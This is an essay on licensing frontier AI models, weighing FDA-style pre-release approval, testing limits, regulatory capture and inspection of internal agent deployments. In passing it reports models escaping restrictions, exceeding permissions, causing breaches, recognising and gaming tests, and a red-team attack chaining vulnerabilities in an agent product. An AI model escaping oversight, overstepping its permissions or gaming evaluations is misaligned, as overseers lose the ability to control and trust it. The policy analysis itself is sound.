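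Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the danger that the model would keep going when it shouldn't.

This is a fairly clear case of a delay changing an outcome. OpenAI gave up a product and its launch month because of its test results. This doesn't show that internal reviews are enough, because OpenAI set the standard itself and could have lowered it. It also made the decision three days after reporting that another model had escaped its restrictions, while politicians and journalists were watching closely. A company under less scrutiny, or with a competitor about to launch something better, might have gone ahead despite the same results.

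### The case for a licence

Licensing would let a regulator decide whether a model can be released. Under the FDA-style system that David Manheim proposed in 2023, developers would have to show that a frontier model was safe enough before releasing it. Under current American law, officials mostly have to find problems after release. The order against Fable 5 shows why that is awkward, because people had already begun to rely on the model when it became unavailable. With licensing, Anthropic and the government could have had the same dispute before the launch.

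A licence requirement would also apply to every developer in the country, so a careful company would no longer lose customers to one that skipped the tests. This would weaken Anthropic's argument for loosening its promise to pause, at least for American competitors. The requirement would not affect foreign competitors unless they wanted to sell in the same market.

Government testers can also find problems that developers miss. In July 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. They then combined the vulnerabilities with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI had early access but attacked the product only after its release, whereas a licence could have required that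 test before release.

### Is there anything to test?

AI researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is safe, whereas drug regulators know roughly what a good trial looks like. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, which makes testing harder. There is also no common scale for rating the severity of techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic has proposed one, based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. If companies and officials had agreed on such a scale before June, the dispute over Fable 5 might have been much shorter.

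A licensing system works less well if its test is poor. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and the regulator's test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The regulator stops four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and approves one dangerous model. If models learn to recognise the test and it flags only 40% of the dangerous ones, three get through, and the regulator still stops as many safe ones. Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how much damage a dangerous model would do, compared with what people lose by waiting for the safe ones.

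Supporters of licensing can reply that a test may be good enough to justify refusing one model without being good enough to prove another safe. OpenAI didn't need a complete theory of safety to see that GPT-6.1 Astra was exceeding its permissions. A regulator could begin with the few dangers that people can test fairly directly, such as hacking, and make no claim about the rest. This reply seems right to me, but such a licence would give the public a much weaker assurance than the one they are used to for medicines.

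### Data, uses and capture

A regulator would also depend on the developer for most of its evidence. Drug regulators rely on trials that companies run themselves, but they can demand the raw data, inspect the clinics and prosecute fraud. An AI regulator would need similar powers, and it could assign and pay the testers itself, as in Gujarat. These measures would deal with a dishonest developer, but they would help less when the developer doesn't know what its own model has done, as OpenAI didn't for weeks after the Medicare breach.

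Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses at particular doses, although American doctors may also prescribe it for illnesses the FDA never considered. But people use the same AI model to write letters, diagnose patients and look for flaws in software. Its developer may also update it every few weeks, and customers connect it to tools that the regulator never saw. A regulator could respond by licensing levels of access instead of uses. For example, it could approve a model for the public with its hacking functions blocked, and examine it again before the developer removed the blocks.

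The remaining worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. In AI, most experts work for the developers or may want to one day, and large companies can afford an application process that would ruin a small one. Outside evaluators with a legal right of access would depend less on a company's goodwill, but somebody would still have to train and pay enough of them. An agency can also be too cautious, since the drug studies suggest that regulators have more to fear from approving a bad product than from delaying a good one.

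Politicians may also want to use a licence for purposes other than safety. China's assessment already covers political opinions. In the United States, Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary described the work on Fable 5 as ensuring its "alignment" with American interests, a phrase broad enough to cover much more than safety. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would limit such uses. The June order included no public standard and did not clearly explain what Anthropic had to do to comply.

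### Danger before release

Even a well-run licensing system for releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the breach at Medicare, because both happened while OpenAI was running agents internally. To prevent accidents like these, a regulator would have to examine a developer's computers before a large training run or a dangerous test, much as biosafety committees examine laboratories before an experiment.

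Such an inspection might be easier than judging a finished model. Engineers can check whether agents can reach the internet, and what share of their activity is monitored, without agreeing on what makes a model safe. METR and Redwood did much of this in three weeks with two people. An inspection could still miss something, as OpenAI's own staff did before the September escape, so the inspector would also need the power to stop a run already under way.
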